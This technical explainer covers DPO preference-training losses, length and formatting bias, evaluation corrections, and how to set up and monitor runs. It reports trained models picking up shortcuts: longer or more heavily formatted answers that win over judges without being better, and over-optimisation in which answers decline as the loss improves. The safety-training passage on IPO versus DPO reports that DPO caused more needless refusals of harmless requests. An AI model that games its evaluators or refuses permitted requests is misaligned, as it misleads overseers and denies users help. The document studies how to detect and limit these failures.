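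$$\sum_{i\le l_p}\log p(y_i)+\alpha\sum_{i>l_p}\log p(y_i)$$

Setting α = 1 gives ordinary DPO, and α = 0 ignores the extra tokens. (This α is unrelated to the one in the length penalty.) If each token adds 0.02 to the log-ratio, the 300-token response has a log-ratio of 6 at α = 1, 4 at α = 0.5 and 2 at α = 0. Its margin over the 100-token response falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and then to zero.

Across six models, LD-DPO's answers were 8% to 38% shorter than DPO's. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average length on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 393 tokens to 308, and the length-corrected score rose from 40.2% to 44.0%. The best α for the three instruction-tuned models was between 0.3 and 0.6. Liu, Bai and colleagues tried ten values of α for their own method but reported only one setting for the length penalty, so their comparison favours LD-DPO.

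A low α discards useful information when the important difference between two responses comes late. If a long solution goes wrong in its last line, the tokens that contain the error may have almost no influence on training. This may be why scores fell when α was too small. Hugging Face's trainer implements the method as `ld_alpha`, which is off by default. A value of 0.5 is a reasonable starting point for chat data, but tasks whose answer comes at the end need a separate check.

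SamPO, introduced in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024), instead samples the same number of tokens from each response. It does not always lead to shorter answers than DPO. In tests by Liu, Bai and colleagues, all six models gave shorter answers with SamPO than with DPO on AlpacaEval 2, but two of them gave longer answers on MT-Bench, a smaller set of chat questions. On MultiPref, Ferrara and colleagues found that the smaller model's answers were about 36 tokens longer with SamPO than with DPO, while the larger model's answers differed little in length.

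### Testing for the shortcut

A raw win rate can hide the problem because the usual judges also prefer long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced the correction used in the scores above. It fits a statistical model of how length differences affect the judge's choices, then estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long.

Correcting for length can reverse a ranking. In one comparison by Meng and colleagues, Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO) had a raw win rate of 28.8% and DPO had 24.9%, but CPO's answers were almost 80% longer. After the correction, CPO's win rate fell to 23.8% and DPO's rose to 26.8%.

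*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) warns that the estimate is unreliable if a model's answers hardly vary in length. If a model never gives a short answer, the data can't show how the judge would have rated one. The paper suggests prompting such a model for shorter or longer answers.

Comparing answers of similar length avoids much of this extrapolation. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) did this for Tülu 2 before and after DPO.

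| Model size | Length before and after DPO | Gain in raw win rate | Gain at matched length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 204 → 283 | 4.7 points | 3.2 points |
| 13B | 193 → 277 | 6.5 points | 5.1 points |
| 70B | 184 → 267 | 8.3 points | 7.0 points |

Length accounted for between a sixth and a third of the apparent gain, so DPO had improved the answers as well as lengthening them.

None of these corrections deals with formatting. To test for formatting bias, a team can repeat Zhang and colleagues' test by stripping one kind of markup from a few hundred formatted responses, without changing the words, and comparing the two versions. These pairs can test both the judge and the trained model's implicit reward. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the bold version 89.5% of the time and the version with emojis 86.75% of the time, so a team that uses a similar judge should strip the formatting from all answers before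 comparing models.

Length is harder to isolate, because shortening an answer also changes its content. Ferrara and colleagues therefore compare how often the implicit reward agrees with the labels on two sets of held-out preference pairs, those that differ clearly in length and those that don't. A model that relies on length does better on the pairs that differ in length. After DPO on MultiPref, the difference was 13 percentage points in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one.

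The same test detected a bias towards formatting. Agreement with the labels was about 7 points higher on pairs that differed in formatting, even though DPO had barely changed how often the models used Markdown in their answers. The test can also reveal overcorrection. With a length penalty of α = 0.005, the difference for length became −4 points in both models, which means they had begun to favour shorter responses.

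## Choosing a loss that limits the failure

Averaging over tokens reduces the length shortcut but leaves two weaknesses of the DPO loss. When every label on a pair agrees, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, without limit. The loss also does not determine the combined probability of the two responses. Researchers have proposed many replacements, and Hugging Face's trainer alone lists 15 loss types. Most address only one of the two weaknesses, so it makes sense to choose a loss based on the failure that appears in a given run. Constrained preference optimisation and AuxDPO, described earlier, address different problems, namely a poor reference model and an inflexible network.

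### Giving the margin a finite target

Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, replaces DPO's log-sigmoid with a squared error. With $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ for the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, the loss on a pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\Big(\Delta_w-\Delta_l-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

At β = 0.1 the target gap is 5, which multiplies the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by 148. Any wider gap raises the loss. If a share $p$ of the labels favours one response, the best gap is $(2p-1)/(2\beta)$. The table compares this with DPO's best gap at β = 0.1.

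| Labels favouring one response | Best gap under DPO | Best gap under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| 90% | 22.0 | 4.0 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | no limit | 5.0 |

DPO in effect maximises the log-odds of winning a comparison, so raising a win probability from 99% to 99.9% counts for as much as raising it from 50% to 91%. IPO maximises the win probability itself, so the step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point. Since a win probability can't exceed 1, the KL penalty can always balance it, and β again controls the result. If two responses start out equally likely and everyone prefers the same one, IPO's policy produces the preferred response 62% of the time at β = 1 and 99.3% of the time at β = 0.1, whereas DPO's policy ends up always producing it.

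Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems with a handful of responses, and later work found several weaknesses. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO controls only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, so the probability of the chosen response can still fall. This happened in the single-token experiment by Razin and colleagues. When *Gradient-Gated DPO* tested both losses on whole responses, the probability fell much less with IPO than with DPO.

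A fixed target can also be too small. Chen and colleagues prove that a pair can have zero IPO loss and still be ranked in the wrong order when the reference model's log-odds favour the rejected response by more than the target. At β = 0.1, this means the reference model gives the rejected response more than 148 times the probability of the chosen one, and the probabilities of long responses often differ by far more than that.

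Fisch and colleagues describe a stranger flaw in IPO. If the data contain the comparisons "first beats second" and "second beats third", IPO with a target gap of 5 for each compared pair separates the first response from the third by 10. Adding the comparison "first beats third" shrinks that separation to 6.7, even though it is further evidence for the first response, because the squared error penalises a gap of 10 for exceeding the target of 5.

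IPO can be too weak in safety training. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, trained eight base models on SafeRLHF. IPO kept answers helpful and seldom caused refusals of harmless requests, but it made the models only slightly safer. DPO made them much safer but caused more needless refusals and worse answers. Both losses were used at their default settings, so a smaller β might have narrowed the difference.

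### Label smoothing and robust DPO

Label smoothing treats every label as if it had a small chance ε of being wrong. It mixes the ordinary loss with the loss for the reversed pair:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_w,y_l)+\varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_l,y_w)$$

With label smoothing $\varepsilon$, a pair with margin $m$ has weight $\sigma(-m)-\varepsilon$ in the gradient. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this weight is zero at a margin of 2.20 and negative above it, so training reduces larger margins. A single label then has the same effect as a vote in which 10% of raters dissented.

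Robust DPO looks similar but subtracts the reversed loss. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derive it for data in which a known share ε of the labels has flipped at random:

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_w,y_l)-\varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Averaged over the random flips, the robust DPO loss equals the DPO loss on the clean labels, so it corrects for wrong labels. But it makes the problem of unlimited margins worse. The weight is now $\sigma(-m)+\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which never falls below 0.125 when ε = 0.1, so the loss on a pair with a single label keeps falling without limit as the margin grows.

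The next table gives the best margins at ε = 0.2 for the earlier example, in which wrong labels reduced an 80% preference to 68%, and for unanimous labels.

| Loss | 68% of labels agree | All labels agree |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.75 | none |
| Label smoothing | 0.44 | 1.39 |
| Robust DPO | 1.39 | none |

Robust DPO recovers the correct margin of 1.39 from the noisy votes, while label smoothing further weakens a preference that the noise had already weakened. With one label per pair, however, only label smoothing gives a finite margin.

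Chowdhury and colleagues prove that robust DPO's estimation error is at most proportional to $\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{d/n}$ for $n$ pairs and $d$ parameters. The proof assumes a log-linear policy, responses that cover its features well, and a known error rate $\varepsilon$. In tests with artificially flipped labels, on film reviews and on Anthropic's dialogue data, robust DPO did better than both DPO and label smoothing. But real errors are rarely random. A judge who favours long answers makes the same mistake repeatedly, and neither robust DPO nor label smoothing corrects for that.

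The robust loss in Hugging Face's trainer takes its error rate from a setting called `label_smoothing`, so someone who wants smaller margins could easily choose this loss by mistake, even though it widens them.

### Taking the target from a reward model

IPO sets the same target for every pair, whether the chosen response is far better or barely better. Fisch and colleagues first train a reward model on the preferences, then train the policy to reproduce its reward differences:

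$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{distill}}=\Big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)-\text{margin}\Big)^2$$

A pair with a reward difference of 0.3 now has a target margin of 0.3. The reward model's outputs are finite, so every target margin is finite too. The loss doesn't require human preference labels, so a team can sample extra responses, score them and add them to the data. If the team computes all the scores in advance, training then takes about as much compute as DPO.

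Fisch and colleagues prove that minimizing this loss gives the RLHF optimum for the reward model if the pairs cover every possible response to every prompt. With a real dataset, the loss still constrains only the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities, so both responses can lose probability together. One of their variants therefore adds the penalty $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. Unlike RLHF's penalty, this one averages over the reference model's responses, so it grows when the policy gives very little probability to responses that the reference model is likely to produce.

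They tested the idea on Reddit summaries with a small PaLM 2 model. One reward model served as the ground truth, relabelling the data and later scoring the results. From the relabelled data they drew training sets in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. They tried seven values of β for DPO and its variants, and seven settings for IPO. When shorter summaries won at least half the time, even though the ground-truth model tended to score longer ones higher, every distillation method beat DPO and IPO. An ensemble of five reward models with different length biases did especially well. When longer summaries usually won, a single reward model gave the best results.

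The benefit was much smaller on ordinary data. On Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, the ensemble method beat the SFT model 65.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for DPO. Distillation is therefore most attractive when a team knows its labels are biased and can build reward models that don't share the bias. Adding the extra KL penalty to plain DPO brought no comparable gain in the summary experiment.

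### Stopping the fall of the chosen response

Policies A and B from the first section provide a quick test of any loss. Policy A has log-ratios of +2 for the chosen response and −4 for the rejected one, and policy B has −4 and −10. A loss that guards against displacement should be clearly lower for A. In the table, $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the two implicit rewards, β is 0.1 and the other settings are illustrative. The losses have different scales, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

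| Loss | Formula for one pair | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(\hat r_w-\hat r_l)$ | 0.437 | 0.437 |
| IPO | $(\Delta_w-\Delta_l-5)^2$ | 1 | 1 |
| DPO with SFT term, α = 0.01 | DPO loss $-\,\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_w)$ | 0.817 | 0.877 |
| DPO-Positive, λ = 5 | $-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_w-\hat r_l-\lambda\max(0,-\hat r_w)\big)$ | 0.437 | 1.620 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.75 | $-\log\sigma(\hat r_w-f\,\hat r_l)$ | 0.474 | 0.533 |
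| Bounded DPO, λ = 0.5 | $-\log\sigma(\hat r_w-\hat r_{\mathrm{mix}})$ | 0.568 | 0.872 |
| Cal-DPO | $-\log\sigma(\Delta_w-\Delta_l)+(\Delta_w-5)^2+(\Delta_l+5)^2$ | 10.0 | 106.0 |

Adding an SFT term is the simplest remedy, and Hugging Face's trainer supports it as a weighted combination of losses, but the term's weight α is hard to choose. DPO pushes the chosen response up with a strength equal to β times the pair's weight, and this strength starts at 0.05. *Rethinking DPO* points out that an SFT term with α = 1 pushes at least ten times as hard, and that the ratio grows because DPO's push fades while α stays constant. In its plots for a single pair, α of 0.1 or less did not fix DPO's weakness, and α of 10 moved the policy far from the reference model.

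Much less may be enough in a real network. Under gradient entanglement, the chosen response stops falling once α exceeds

$$c\,\Big(\frac{g_w\cdot g_l}{\|g_w\|^2}-1\Big)$$

where $c$ is the strength of DPO's own push. In the earlier example with $\|g_w\|^2=4$ and $g_w\cdot g_l=5$, that is a quarter of $c$, or 0.0125 at the start of training. The right number also depends on the code. If the SFT loss averages over the tokens of a 200-token response, α = 1 amounts to only 0.005 per response, a tenth of DPO's initial push.

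The SFT term trains the model to imitate the chosen responses, so it helps only to the extent that those responses are worth imitating. It is reasonable to use when they come from experts or a stronger model. In a delta-learning dataset, where the chosen responses may be weaker than the model's own, it would make the model worse. On the refusal data, filtering out similar pairs raised refusals more than adding an SFT term did.

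DPO-Positive, which Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues introduced in *Smaug* (2024), adds a penalty to the DPO loss that applies only when the chosen response falls below its reference probability. They reported that this fall was worst in datasets whose paired responses differ by only a few edits, although Razin and colleagues later found that edit distance did not predict it. When the penalty applies with a weight of λ = 5, the loss pushes the chosen response up six times as strongly as it pushes the rejected one down. *Rethinking DPO* objects that the penalty is finite, so a policy can still minimize the loss by driving the rejected response's probability to zero while the chosen one's stays low. In the paper's toy test, both DPO and DPO-Positive could raise the probability of responses outside the data. The objection is correct about where the minimum lies, but it is less clear that training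 goes there, since the stronger push would reverse the fall in all but the most entangled pairs.

### Weakening the push against the rejected response

Other losses leave the chosen response's term unchanged and weaken the rejected response's term. DPO-Shift multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor $f$ below 1. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proves that this changes the chosen response's log-probability, relative to a DPO step, by an amount proportional to $1-f$ and to the dot product of the two responses' gradients. The product was positive for 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs, so the chosen response's log-probability usually ends up higher than under DPO. The margin between the two responses also shrinks, so the paper recommends keeping $f$ close to 1.

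That advice limits how much the method can do. In the entangled example above, the chosen response keeps falling unless $f$ is below 0.8. When *Gradient-Gated DPO* tested DPO-Shift, the chosen responses fell by 10.6, only slightly less than with ordinary DPO. Yang, Jiang and colleagues still report that DPO-Shift scores higher than DPO on MT-Bench for Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B.

A single factor also treats every pair alike. *MaPPO* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead sets the factor for each pair to the difference between the two responses' reward-model scores, which range from 0 to 1. In one example, both responses solve an arithmetic problem correctly and score 0.95 and 0.91, so the factor is 0.04 and the loss does little except raise the chosen response's probability. DPO lowered that response's log-probability from −14.3 to −121.5, while MaPPO raised it to −10.4. The log-probability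 of the rejected response, which was also correct, still fell from −43.4 to −321.1, presumably because training on other pairs affected it.

Bounded DPO limits how much the policy can gain by suppressing the rejected response. In the rejected response's implicit reward, it replaces the policy's probability with a mixture, $\lambda\pi_\theta+(1-\lambda)\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which never drops below $(1-\lambda)$ times the reference probability. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, suppression can add at most 0.069 to the margin, and any further increase has to come from the chosen response. *Rethinking DPO*, which introduced the method, proves that for a dataset with one pair, the chosen response keeps at least $(1-\lambda)$ of its reference probability if the loss falls at every step. In a real run, the average loss can fall while the loss on some pairs rises, and the guarantee doesn't cover those pairs.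 The loss on a single pair is lowest when the policy puts all its probability on the chosen response, so this method also needs a limit on training.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* weakens the push only when the rejected response is already rare, which is when the squeezing effect is strongest. It computes the geometric mean $s$ of the response's token probabilities and multiplies the rejected log-ratio by a gate:

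$$g=\sigma\big(50\,(s-0.10)\big)$$

At a mean token probability of 0.2, the gate is 0.99, so training proceeds almost as in DPO. The gate falls to 0.5 at a probability of 0.1 and to 0.03 at a probability of 0.03. The next table shows how log-probabilities changed when Pythia-410M was trained on Anthropic's dialogue data.

| Loss | Chosen responses | Unrelated responses | Gap between chosen and rejected |
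|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.9 | −27.6 | +14.5 |
| DPO-Shift | −10.6 | −25.1 | +14.8 |
| IPO | −1.0 | −7.8 | +8.5 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.0 | −3.0 | +7.8 |
| Gated DPO | +1.2 | −1.4 | +8.5 |

This is the most direct comparison of how well these losses prevent displacement. The test comes from the paper that introduced the gate, so the gate's first place matters less than the size of the differences. The test also used a tiny model and trained it for five or six epochs, longer than most DPO runs. Gating also improved the likelihood of the chosen responses on three other models, two of them with 7 billion parameters.

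### Anchoring each response separately

Cal-DPO gives each response's log-ratio its own target, which at β = 0.1 is +5 for the chosen response and −5 for the rejected one. Once both are on target, adding the same constant to each raises the loss, so policies A and B are no longer equivalent.

Anchored Preference Optimization (APO) does this more gently. Its "zero" version minimises $-\sigma(\hat r_w)+\sigma(\hat r_l)$, which raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one independently. The sigmoid flattens as a response's probability moves away from its value under the reference model, so the loss pushes it less. Hugging Face recommends this version when the chosen responses are better than the model's own. A second version, `apo_down`, intentionally lowers the probability of both responses and suits a model whose own responses are already better than the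 chosen ones.

Cherednichenko and Klypa's loss, Suan, anchors both responses to the reference model with the penalty

$$\beta\sum_{y\in\{y_w,y_l\}}\log\cosh\Big(\frac12\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big)$$

Suan's penalty for moving away from the reference model is near zero for small changes and grows steadily for large ones, but its pull never exceeds β/2, so it can't overwhelm the preference term. The preference term compares the policy's raw probabilities, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin have almost no influence. On Gemma 2, the probability of the chosen responses fell markedly under DPO but not under Suan. On Llama 3.1, increasing β kept the Suan-trained model steadily closer to the reference model, whereas the DPO-trained model's drift did not follow β predictably and its answers collapsed at β = 0.01.

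### Limiting drift to responses outside the data

An anchor on the labelled responses doesn't show where the rest of the probability goes. Proximalized Preference Optimization (PRO), from Guo and colleagues, tries to account for the rest with almost no extra computation. It groups all unlabelled responses into one "hyper response", whose probability is 1 minus the total probability of the labelled ones. PRO then extends DPO's regulariser, which compares responses only within labelled pairs, to also compare each labelled response with this group.

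Guo and colleagues prove that if the regulariser covers every response individually, all unlabelled responses have the same ratio $C$ of trained to reference probability at the optimum. Preferred responses have a higher ratio and dispreferred responses a lower one. This result rules out policy D from the second section. With the hyper response, the guarantee covers only the total probability of the unlabelled responses. The guarantee also requires a policy flexible enough to set each probability separately and a regularisation strength that gives the loss a minimum.

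For long texts, the guarantee about the total rules out very little. If both labelled responses have probabilities around $e^{-40}$, the hyper response has a probability of almost exactly 1 under any sensible policy, and one meaningless text could dominate the group without changing its total. Guo and colleagues answer that nearly all unlabelled responses start out so unlikely that a moderate rise leaves them rare, but that doesn't exclude a large rise in one of them. The comparison with the group is still useful. Since the group's log-ratio is close to zero, comparing a labelled response with it produces the penalty $\log\cosh(\hat r/2)$, the same function as in Suan, so in practice PRO anchors the labelled responses.

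Chi-squared preference optimisation restrains how far a response's probability rises above its reference probability. It replaces DPO's implicit reward, $\beta\log\rho$, with $\beta(\rho+\log\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the response's probability divided by its reference probability. At β = 0.1, a response with an implicit reward of 1 would be about 22,000 times as likely as under the reference model in DPO, but only about eight times as likely with the extra term. The extra term is close to zero when $\rho$ is small, so this loss does little to stop chosen responses from becoming rare.

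The χPO loss has a better guarantee than DPO. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) bounds how far the trained policy falls short of a good comparison policy. With the best choice of β and no approximation error, the shortfall is at most proportional to $\sqrt{\mathcal{C}}\,\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the statistical error and $\mathcal{C}$ measures how well the reference model covers the comparison policy. Covering that one policy is a weaker requirement than the global coverage behind DPO's guarantee. The theorem assumes that the responses in the preference pairs were sampled from the reference model, that rewards are bounded, and that the network can come close to the optimum. Even then, $\mathcal{C}$ can be enormous for long responses, because small differences between the two policies at each token multiply over the length of the response.

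### Whether the gains survive equal tuning

A new loss can look better because its inventors tuned it more carefully than the baseline. Cherednichenko and Klypa chose Suan's settings through their own tests but left the competing methods at their defaults in the main comparison. Tuning DPO alone can change results a great deal, as the effect of β on Mistral 7B's scores showed earlier. Lan and colleagues report that replacing DPO with MaPPO raised the score on the same benchmark from 18.2 to 30.6, a gain large enough to deserve an independent test.

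Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) made the fairest comparison so far in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They compared DPO with seven other losses, including IPO, SimPO, Cal-DPO and APO-Zero, using the same two stages of SFT and preference training for each. In the main experiments, they tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each loss. The tests covered summaries, chat and mathematics, with models of 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. After tuning, many of the published advantages disappeared, and every alternative performed about as well as DPO or worse.

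The remaining difference was between losses that compare the two responses, such as DPO and IPO, and losses that score each response separately, such as Cal-DPO and APO-Zero. The losses that compare responses did better, mainly on tasks of intermediate difficulty. Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute this to biases specific to each prompt. The reason may be that anything both responses share cancels in a comparison, so the model doesn't have to learn it. The same cancellation lets both responses lose probability, so if this reading is right, anchoring their probabilities would give up some of the benefit of comparing them.

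The ORPO and ASFT losses combine an SFT term with a preference term and skip the separate SFT stage. In tests, both worked better when SFT came first and the preference loss had no SFT term. This is mild evidence against mixing SFT into preference training by default, although neither loss is the same as DPO with an SFT term.

These results show that changing the loss is unlikely to improve a run without these failures. They don't show that the remedies fail to prevent the failures they target, because a chat benchmark may not detect a fall in the probability of chosen responses and wouldn't have revealed the loss of refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiment. It makes sense to tune ordinary DPO first, check whether a specific failure is doing harm, and only then try a loss from the table, testing several settings against the tuned baseline.

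| Symptom | Candidate loss | Cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margins keep growing on pairs with one label | IPO or label smoothing | Some badly ranked pairs stay wrong | Clear theory; IPO no better than tuned DPO on general quality |
| Many labels are wrong at random | Robust DPO | Needs an estimate of the error rate; margins grow faster | Proof and tests with artificial errors |
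| Labels favour a trait such as length | Distillation from several reward models | Training the reward models | One well-tuned study; small gain on unbiased data |
| Good chosen responses become rarer and answers get worse | Small SFT term or DPO-Positive | Pulls the model towards the chosen responses, even mediocre ones | Moderate for the SFT term, from the refusal experiment; weaker for DPO-Positive |
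| Training keeps suppressing rejected responses that are already rare | Gated or bounded DPO | One or more extra settings; smaller margins | Mostly the inventors' own tests |
| Both responses lose probability | Cal-DPO, APO-Zero, Suan or PRO | Cal-DPO and APO-Zero may lower general quality | Good for Cal-DPO on one small model; limited for the others |
| Probability moves to responses that nobody compared | Chi-squared regularisation, or distillation with newly sampled responses | Limits useful changes too, or requires sampling and scoring | Mainly theory, under strong assumptions |

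## Setting up and monitoring a training run

Before switching to another loss, a team should try ordinary DPO with sensible settings, rule out errors in the code, and find out when further training stops helping. Finding that point matters more than in supervised training, because DPO's loss can keep improving long after the model's answers start getting worse.

### First settings

For full fine-tuning, a reasonable first run uses a β of 0.1, a learning rate between $5\times10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$, batches of 64 to 128 pairs and one epoch (one pass over the data). Adapters need a higher learning rate, and Hugging Face suggests about $10^{-5}$.

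The table compares the August 2026 defaults of Hugging Face's trainer with six published recipes. The first three come from Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, which lists settings for reproducing published work. The summary recipe comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. The last two come from *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024) and *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026).

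| Recipe | β | Learning rate | Pairs per batch | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainer defaults | 0.1 | $10^{-6}$ | 8 per GPU | 3 |
| Original DPO paper | 0.1 | $10^{-6}$ | 64 | not listed |
| DPO with reference updates | 0.05 | $10^{-6}$ | not listed | 1 |
| DPO with a small SFT term | 0.01 | $5\times10^{-7}$ | not listed | 1 |
| Reddit summaries, Pythia | seven values | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 128 | 1 |
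| Cohere 7B and 35B | six values | $5\times10^{-6}$ or $10^{-5}$ | 32 | 1 |
| Adapters, 7B to 34B models | 0.1 | $10^{-5}$ | 64 | several |

The default β and learning rate match those in the original paper, but the number of updates may not. UltraFeedback has about 62,600 training pairs, so one epoch in batches of 64 takes 978 updates. On a single GPU, training with the defaults would take 23,475 updates at the same learning rate, 24 times as many. Copying a recipe from the index can instead lead to too few updates, because the index lists each paper's batch size as the batch size per GPU. Anyone who runs the original paper's recipe on eight GPUs gets batches of 512 and only 122 updates per epoch.

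The default schedule also starts at the full learning rate, whereas several of these recipes raise it gradually over the first 100 to 150 updates. A short warm-up has little downside and protects the model from large early updates.

Recommended values of β have fallen. An older version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* gave 0.1 to 0.5 as the typical range, while several recipes in the newer index use 0.01. If the first run works but changes the model too little, the next runs could use β values of 0.03 and 0.01, each with two or three learning rates.

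### Why β doesn't limit drift during training

Unlike the RLHF objective, the DPO loss has no KL penalty on responses sampled from the policy. Its β only scales the gradient and determines how far apart the two log-ratios must move before a pair's weight becomes small.

In DPO, β multiplies the gradient, but this scaling has little effect in practice. Adam, the usual optimiser, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so making β ten times smaller leaves the first updates about the same size, and the learning rate controls how far they move the model.

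The more important effect of β is on how quickly a pair's weight fades. The weight falls from 0.5 to 0.1 when the gap between the two log-ratios reaches 2.2/β, which is 4.4 at β = 0.5, 22 at β = 0.1 and 220 at β = 0.01. A small β therefore keeps each pair's weight high until the gap is much larger. But the weight never reaches zero, and the gap depends on only two responses, so no value of β caps the KL divergence.

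Raheja and Pochhi (2026) write in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimal solution, not during training. Lambert describes DPO's final KL divergence as "static", meaning that the data and β determine it in advance. Both descriptions assume that training reaches an optimum. When each pair has a single label, there is no optimum to reach, so the learning rate and the number of updates determine where the run ends.

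β still influences the result. In the experiments on Reddit summaries, runs with a smaller β ended further from the reference model. But the KL divergence went on rising almost throughout the epoch, so a team that needs a limit has to measure the divergence and stop the run itself. The measurement needs answers sampled from the policy, because the implicit rewards in the training log cover only responses from the dataset.

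### How answers get worse while the loss improves

Over-optimisation was a known problem in RLHF before DPO existed. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used one reward model in place of human judges and trained a second on its labels. They found that optimising too hard against the second model could lower the first model's score.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that with DPO, too, the win rate first rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. The researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

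The decline often began within the first epoch. Most weakly constrained runs did best after about a quarter of the data, or roughly 180 updates, only 30 of them after the warm-up. The smallest model drifted furthest and declined almost immediately. IPO was less prone to the problem and showed little or no decline with the largest model. A length penalty did not remove the decline, so longer answers can't be the whole cause.

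With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the curve

$$\text{win rate}\approx d\,(a-b\log d)$$

fitted the results well. It peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the data, so a team can't borrow the best KL divergence from another project. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, which is a reason not to read much into the exact formula.

Later studies found the peak at other points in training, so no fixed amount of training is safe across such different set-ups. When Shi and colleagues trained two Cohere models, performance under DPO and IPO tended to decline after about 1,000 updates, roughly halfway through an epoch. Their learning rates were 10 to 20 times those of the summary experiments. When Barla and colleagues trained adapters on UltraFeedback, every model's win rate rose for the first few epochs and then dropped. In the dialogue experiment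 by Park and colleagues, described earlier, the peak came within a tenth of an epoch.

The validation loss doesn't locate the peak either. In the summary experiments, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward was closely related to the win rate among models of the same size. Barla and colleagues found that checkpoints with a higher validation loss often won more comparisons, so choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss meant choosing a worse model. This is probably because a few confident mistakes dominate the average. One held-out pair with a margin of −5 adds as much to the loss as about seven pairs with a margin of zero, so the loss can rise even while the model's answers improve.

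Checking the quality of answers during training seems practical enough to allow early stopping. Barla and colleagues reject early stopping because they say nobody can monitor answer quality during training. But in their own experiments, generating and judging answers to 805 prompts took about half an hour for an 8-billion-parameter model, while one epoch of training took 3.6 hours. With a smaller set of prompts, regular checks would take little time.

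An alternative, PEPO, trains several adapters on separate parts of the data. When it generates text, it scores each candidate token by the lowest probability that any adapter gives it, so a token scores highly only if every adapter gives it a high probability. With enough adapters, the win rate levelled off instead of falling. On a Llama 8B model, PEPO beat the starting model 76.1% of the time, compared with 70.7% for chi-squared preference optimisation and 69.7% for DPO with an SFT term. Its disadvantages are that every adapter has to process every token and that it doesn't produce a single model that could be trained further.

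*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) reweights the existing data to approximate samples from the current policy. In summarisation tests, this kept the KL divergence low and avoided over-optimisation for two epochs, even when β was small. A reward model scored those results, so they need confirmation from people or an independent judge.

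### What the first loss value can reveal

Before the first update, the policy and the reference model should be identical, so both implicit rewards are zero, every margin is zero, and the DPO loss is ln 2, or about 0.693. If any of these values differs, something is wrong.

Hugging Face's trainer runs no evaluations by default and logs averages over ten updates, which can hide a small error. Turning on `eval_on_start` avoids this by evaluating the model on held-out pairs before training begins. The reward accuracy is uninformative at that stage because both responses in every pair have the same reward.

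A common cause of a wrong first value is using the wrong reference checkpoint, such as the base model from before SFT. This can easily happen with adapters. If the code gets the reference by switching off an adapter that also holds the SFT updates, the reference becomes the base model. With the wrong reference, the rewards for chosen and rejected responses both start far from zero.

The `reference_free` option in Cerebras' *Source code for modelzoo.common.pytorch.model_utils.DPOLoss* can have a similar effect. It ignores the supplied reference model and assumes one that gives every response equal probability. If the chosen and rejected responses had log-probabilities of −40 and −38, the first loss would be 0.798 at β = 0.1. Long responses can have much larger differences in log-probability, which would move the first loss much further from 0.693.

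Loading the policy and reference model in different numerical precisions causes smaller errors. When a user gives Hugging Face's trainer only a model's name, it loads the model in 32-bit precision by default. If the user loads the reference separately in 16-bit precision, the two copies will compute slightly different log-probabilities. A consistent error of 0.01 per token adds up to 2 over 200 tokens, which is a false reward of 0.2 at β = 0.1.

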